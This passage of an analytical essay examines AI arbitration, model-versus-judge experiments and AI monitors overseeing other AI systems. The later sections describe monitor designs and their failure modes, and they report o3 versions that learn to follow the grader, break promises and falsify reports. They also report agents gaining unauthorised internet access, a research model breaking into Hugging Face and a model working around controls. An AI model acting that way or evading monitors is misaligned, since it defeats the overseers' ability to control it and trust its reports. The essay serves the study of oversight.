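Because the parties never see the AI's draft, they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after ten minutes. The association could help reassure them by publishing how often its arbitrators change the draft's result and how many of the errors planted in test cases they catch.

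Requiring consent answers the objection that an accurate system has no right to rule, but it also limits demand. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association advertises savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, but those figures come from early testing and don't measure whether the awards are right.

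### Comparing models with judges

The legal scholar Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran have run the most direct comparisons of language models with judges, by giving models cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) first repeated an experiment that had tested 31 judges and 91 law students, this time with GPT-4o. The case was an appeal by a military commander convicted of helping an army commit war crimes, and it had four versions. An earlier decision by the court supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court. The defendant's attitude should have made no legal difference. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, 100 in all.

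Like the students, GPT-4o tended to follow the earlier decision and ignored the defendant's remorse. The judges gave the earlier decision little weight and were more lenient when the defendant was remorseful. When he was remorseful and the earlier decision supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students about 91% of the time and the judges only about 40%. Three judges gave reasons that contradicted their own verdicts, which GPT-4o never did, but the judges had only an hour.

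Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version. When the earlier decision supported conviction, all the real judges who saw the contemptuous defendant upheld the conviction, compared with about 40% of those who saw the remorseful one. Each group had only about eight judges, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even so, it applied the law competently but failed to predict what judges would do.

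A second experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), compared 61 judges with 200 runs of GPT-5. A woman had suffered injuries worth $750,000 in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. Judges who sat in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota had to work out which state was most closely connected to the dispute and use its law. *Silicon Formalism* treats this as the state where both people lived. The judges followed the law 52% of the time, and GPT-5 followed it every time.

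Some of that gap probably comes from how the designers defined the right answer. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one correct result, since judges must weigh several factors. Wyoming's rule is much clearer. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and 45% in South Dakota. GPT-5 still did better than the judges in Wyoming, but by much less than in the headline figures.

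The judges may also have been trying to avoid an unfair result. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. The experiment counted departures from the law as errors, but in 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

In legal scholarship, formalism means strictly following the rules, and legal realism is the view that judges also respond to policy and fairness. A formalist would say that GPT-5 is the better judge. Posner and Saran lean the other way in their first paper. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like law students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than the professionals too. This doesn't follow, because students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's remorse. A stronger reason for caution is that rules sometimes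 produce results almost nobody wants, and a judge who never departs from the rules can't prevent this. But litigants need to know what the law requires of them, and a judge who quietly ignores an unpopular rule makes that harder.

Results varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while GPT-4.1 did so in 50% of cases. GPT-4.1 was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one, apparently because it always chose the state where the two people lived. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors. GPT-5's test was also narrow. Its 200 runs repeated eight versions of one case, so they are little evidence of how it would handle a contract or a divorce.

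Both experiments also supplied the facts. The war-crimes file included a statement both sides accepted, and an earlier judge had already made findings about the accident. Following the law perfectly in such cases does not show that a model can tell which of two witnesses is lying.

### What courts will enforce

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award after he had relied on an AI tool that invented every legal citation in it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. The court annulled the award because of how the arbitrator had reached it. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that getting the law wrong would not have been enough on its own.

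Lawyers describe the limit on arbitrators' use of AI differently. Mayer Brown says AI may assist an arbitrator but may not drive the decision, which would rule out handing it to even a very accurate model. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* puts more weight on the invented sources and says the use of AI was not in itself the issue. On that reading, an AI-written award with no mistakes might survive a challenge.

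US law is also unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that federal law doesn't clearly define arbitration, and quotes an expert who questions whether an award is enforceable if no human signs off on it. The American Arbitration Association's system avoids this problem because a human arbitrator issues every award.

Some scholars think the law should eventually allow AI a larger role. Eidenmüller and Varesis (2020), in *What is an Arbitration?*, argue that the concept of arbitration doesn't require a human, and that the New York Convention could accommodate awards made entirely by AI. Eidenmüller's later argument that token voters guess instead of judging is compatible with this position, because an AI could apply the law to the evidence and give reasons.

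A rule against delegating decisions to AI models may become harder to enforce as the models improve. The Quebec arbitrator's award contained invented citations that the losing side could find. If a better model had written the award with real citations and sound reasoning, the losing side might never have known that the arbitrator had left the decision to a machine.

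## Accurate AI models as overseers of other AI systems

AI companies use models to oversee other models because their systems do far more than staff could check. They do this openly, whereas an arbitrator who lets an AI model decide a case may have reason to hide it. Some objections to AI judges also don't apply to this kind of oversight, because an AI agent has no right to a hearing when a monitor blocks its action, and the company that runs both systems has chosen the arrangement. The main doubts are whether the overseer is accurate and whether it stays accurate once it has power over other systems.

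### What AI overseers already decide

Some AI overseers influence a model during training, before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a set of software tests or another AI model. People design the grader but can't review every score, so if it rewards confident mistakes, the model will learn to make more of them.

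Other overseers monitor models as they work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI covers research, use by its own staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the safeguards in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models, because it can't yet count on their training to prevent harm. After that, it relies more on the models' training and on classifiers, programs that pick out dangerous requests. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days.

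| Situation | What the automated overseer does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A model attempts a training task | Grades the attempt | Design the grader |
| A coding agent proposes a risky action | Sends it back to the user | Decide whether to allow it |
| A long-running agent seems to be crossing a safety boundary | Pauses the session and alerts the user | Resume the session if the alarm was false |
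| A research model reaches the internet | Stops the job and alerts security staff | Investigate |
| Customers may be misusing a released model | Searches for evidence, including across accounts | Help to check the cases |

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring. Activation probes first check a model's internal calculations for warning patterns. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come next, followed by a human response. If an early layer wrongly dismisses a case, people may never see it.

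OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and asks testers to look for weaknesses. These tests are much closer to an overseer's job than a forecasting tournament is, but they also have limits. Before restoring staff access to a long-running model after a pause, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to similar incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

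### Why people can't check everything

OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work on a single mathematics problem. Suppose each agent takes 100 actions, and a person needs one minute to check an action. Checking all one million actions would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people.

Suppose 1% of a million actions are harmful, and an AI overseer flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9,500 harmful actions and 9,900 harmless ones, so just over half its warnings would be false. At a minute each, eight people could check all 19,400 in about a week, which is 98% less time than they would need to check every action.

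AI can also notice things that people miss. Researchers at OpenAI describe using reasoning models to review real conversations for signs that a model had failed its user, and say the method can identify misbehaviour that the users hadn't noticed. Additional human reviewers reading the same conversations might also have missed it.

Speed is another argument for letting a monitor act on its own. On September 20, 2026, a research agent at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it should not have had. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That removes a technical delay, but people can still take hours to reach the decision. A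 monitor that could stop the job itself would avoid both delays, so an automatic stop makes sense when a model reaches the internet.

Monitoring is also expensive, so companies have to decide which models need it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI made it mandatory for its most capable training runs after a research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. That model was running unmonitored, with the AI overseer switched off, because people at OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

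These arguments are strong reasons to let AI screen actions and pause suspicious ones, but weaker reasons to let it make final decisions, since people could still review the cases it flags.

### A predictor that can only block

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose giving an AI predictor a more formal power to block an AI agent's actions as a safeguard. The predictor, called Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without having goals of its own.

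1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The Scientist AI generates theories about the situation and gives each a probability based on the evidence.
3. It uses these theories to estimate the probability that the action would cause a specified harm.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold that people have set, software blocks the action.

Bengio's predictor is appealing as an overseer because it would have no goal that depends on whether a task is finished. An agent that has learned to finish tasks may underestimate a risk that would require it to stop.

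In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how cautious such a system should be. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being correct and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a 10% chance and implies a 40% risk. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. If the threshold for blocking an action is 5%, a predictor that uses the average will allow it. A cautious predictor uses the most alarming theory that is still plausible, which here gives a 40% risk, so it will block the action.

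The paper proves that, once the system has seen enough evidence, this cautious estimate will probably be at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes, among other things, that the correct theory is among those the system considers. In practice, a real AI system could only approximate the probabilities. A system that responds to every plausible warning will also block many useful actions.

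The threshold also makes it harder to choose a predictor by its forecasting record. If letting a harmful action through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. Suppose a predictor assigns a 0.05% chance of harm to actions whose true chance is 1%. The system will let all of them through, and 10,000 in every million will cause harm. Yet the error adds only (0.01 − 0.0005)², or about 0.00009, to the predictor's expected Brier score. An excellent score on questions about elections would be almost no evidence that a predictor avoids this kind of mistake.

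### Knowing without reporting

A predictor without goals could still give misleading answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and to make such predictions in general it may have to keep track of the theft and the picture. But the owners see a diamond on the screen and think the real one is safe.

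The owners could train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", by rewarding it for correct answers in cases where they knew the truth. But at least two kinds of reporter would do well: one that translates the predictor's information about the vault into answers, and one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If the owners trained the reporter on 10,000 ordinary days, both kinds could get every answer right. They would disagree only when the video was misleading, which is when the owners need the correct answer.

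Adding examples of fake pictures would help with that trick, but not with tricks the owners don't understand. The owners could also favour whichever reporter is simpler, on the theory that telling the truth takes less work than imitating a person's mistakes. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (Christiano et al., 2021) points out that this may be false. A very large predictor might represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge would be harder than predicting what a person would say. The report gives no complete solution.

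The same thing can happen when a company trains an overseer on human reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 980 of 1,000 actions and miss something in the other 20. An overseer that copies the reviewers will score 100% against their answers, while one that reports the truth will score 98%. Training will therefore favour the overseer that copies, even if the system has enough information to recognise all 20 mistakes.

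Some evidence suggests that models can represent things without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even though neither the instructions nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

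Overseers often rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that improvements in basic training tend to make models better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls these two abilities imperfect measures of the problem.

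Activation probes may help because they measure a model's internal activity directly. But researchers usually train probes on examples that people have labelled, so a probe may detect what looks harmful to people instead of what is harmful. Bengio's design is meant to avoid this by treating people's statements as evidence to explain, so that "the reviewer approved" and "the action was safe" are separate claims. People would still have to check whether what the system represents as "safe" matches what they mean by it, and they could do so only on cases they understood.

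### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

An overseer that reports every problem it detects can still miss harmful actions. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 1% of them harmful, and the overseer misses 5% of the harmful ones. Then 500 harmful actions go undetected. But if the agent and the overseer learned from similar data, the agent may take harmful actions because it misclassifies them as safe, and the overseer may make the same mistake. If these shared errors raise the overseer's miss rate to 60%, 6,000 harmful actions go undetected.

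*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models make the same mistakes, starting from a similarity measure that corrects for chance agreement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 90%, they have 8 of the 18 percentage points of extra agreement that were possible, a similarity of 8/18, or about 0.44. In this example, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. The paper refines the measure to account for whether models chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

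The group then had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges didn't see the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84.

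Accuracy explains some of that correlation, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but were all still statistically significant, so the judges did seem to favour models similar to themselves.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though they compared each model only with models from other developers. So as overseers and agents improve, each may make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger fraction of the mistakes that remain.

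This evidence is limited because the models are old, similarity could be measured only on multiple-choice questions, and a correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. The 60% in the example above is invented, so a company would have to measure the overlap between its own agents and overseers, using harmful actions instead of exam questions.

Shared errors also affect the choice of a second overseer. Suppose the first misses 500 of 10,000 harmful actions. A similar overseer that also misses 5% of harmful actions overall might miss 60% of those 500, because the two share errors, and leave 300 undetected. A different kind of overseer that misses 10% of harmful actions, independently of the first, would leave only 50, so a company should choose this one even though it is less accurate.

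Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although their teachers were only 79.2% accurate. The stronger models generally gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. Ranking overseers by accuracy alone would therefore leave out much of what makes them useful.

### When models learn to please the grader

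An overseer's record can also go out of date because the models it oversees change in response to it. Højmark's group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this with four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

The researchers wanted to know whose preferences the model would follow when its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They created thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained copies of the model on them, because a model that was told the preferences in its instructions might have treated the exercise as a test. Some copies learned that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, while other copies learned the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, so a model had no independent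 reason to choose either.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more likely to follow any preference it had read about.

Højmark's group then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

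| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, about twice as high for the early version and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

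The late version had already broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the largest change was that the model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is partly encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a grader with the right standards can improve behaviour, but the improvement may depend on the model believing that a grader is checking for honesty.

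Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect on two other models. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues found mixed results on some coding tests, and o3 is now an old model. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that companies give the models they release. But the researchers define graders broadly enough to include monitors that watch a model after release, and the same concern applies to those monitors. Separately, OpenAI has reported that a long-running model sometimes worked around controls that checked its actions one at a time.

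A monitor's success rate could fall without any change to the monitor if the model it oversees adapts to it. Suppose a model takes 90 obviously harmful actions and 10 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 99% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones, missing about five in total. The company then trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor flags. If the model gives up all the obvious actions, the monitor will miss only four. If it instead replaces half of them with subtle ones and gives up the rest, there will be 55 subtle actions and the monitor will miss 22. In both cases, the monitor's success rate will fall from about 95% to 60%.

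The company could keep its monitor's alerts out of training to give the model less opportunity to learn what the monitor flags, but it would then lose a way to correct bad behaviour. OpenAI lists monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion" as a separate problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. But a fall in alerts could mean that a model behaves better, or only that its behaviour has become harder for the monitor to recognise.

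### Keeping people in control

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

AI agents take too many actions for a person to approve each one, but people could still decide what counts as harm, set the thresholds, and keep the power to stop both the agents and their overseers. Even a monitor that can only pause an agent determines which actions go ahead unchecked, just as a fraud model that shows bank officers only the riskiest transfers determines which ones they never review. People therefore need a way to find out what the monitor misses.

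A company could use overseers from different developers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that no single research team can explore every useful kind of test. An outside developer would also have less reason to ignore problems that could delay a product. However, Goel's group found that models from different developers share mistakes, so their overseers may miss the same problems. Before relying on two overseers, a company could give them the same hidden test cases and count the harmful actions both missed. A company using a competitor's overseer would also have to let it see confidential work.

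Letting users overrule a monitor corrects false alarms, but nobody appeals when the monitor wrongly lets something through. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a long session, for example, the user can examine what happened and let the agent continue. Users can also make mistakes, especially when they want the work finished. In the earlier example with a million actions, the monitor flagged 9,900 harmless actions and 9,500 harmful ones, and missed 500 harmful ones. If users overrule 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct warnings, they will allow 8,910 harmless actions and 950 harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that go ahead will nearly triple, from 500 to 1,450. A company could let users overrule minor warnings and send serious ones to someone with no stake in the task.

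Outside assessors can examine both an AI model and how its developer monitors it. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams applying their own methods. But a test of a model doesn't necessarily show how well its developer monitors it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to participating companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies approved which private information METR could publish.

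In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

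An assessor who works inside a company can look for problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Researchers saw the change in o3, for example, only because they could compare versions from different stages of training. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an article calling for outside assessments of training runs. Apollo would benefit from more demand for such work, but its o3 results support the case for it. Assessors could also check the evidence that companies give for continuing to train a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An assessor could ask that this documentation include how often the monitors miss hidden test cases, and whether they miss more as the model improves.

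Embedded assessors are much too slow to replace monitors, which have to react within minutes. Under the announced terms, they also influence companies mainly through their reports, so a company could still carry on after reading an alarming one. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare their methods, but it may also overlook the same danger at both.
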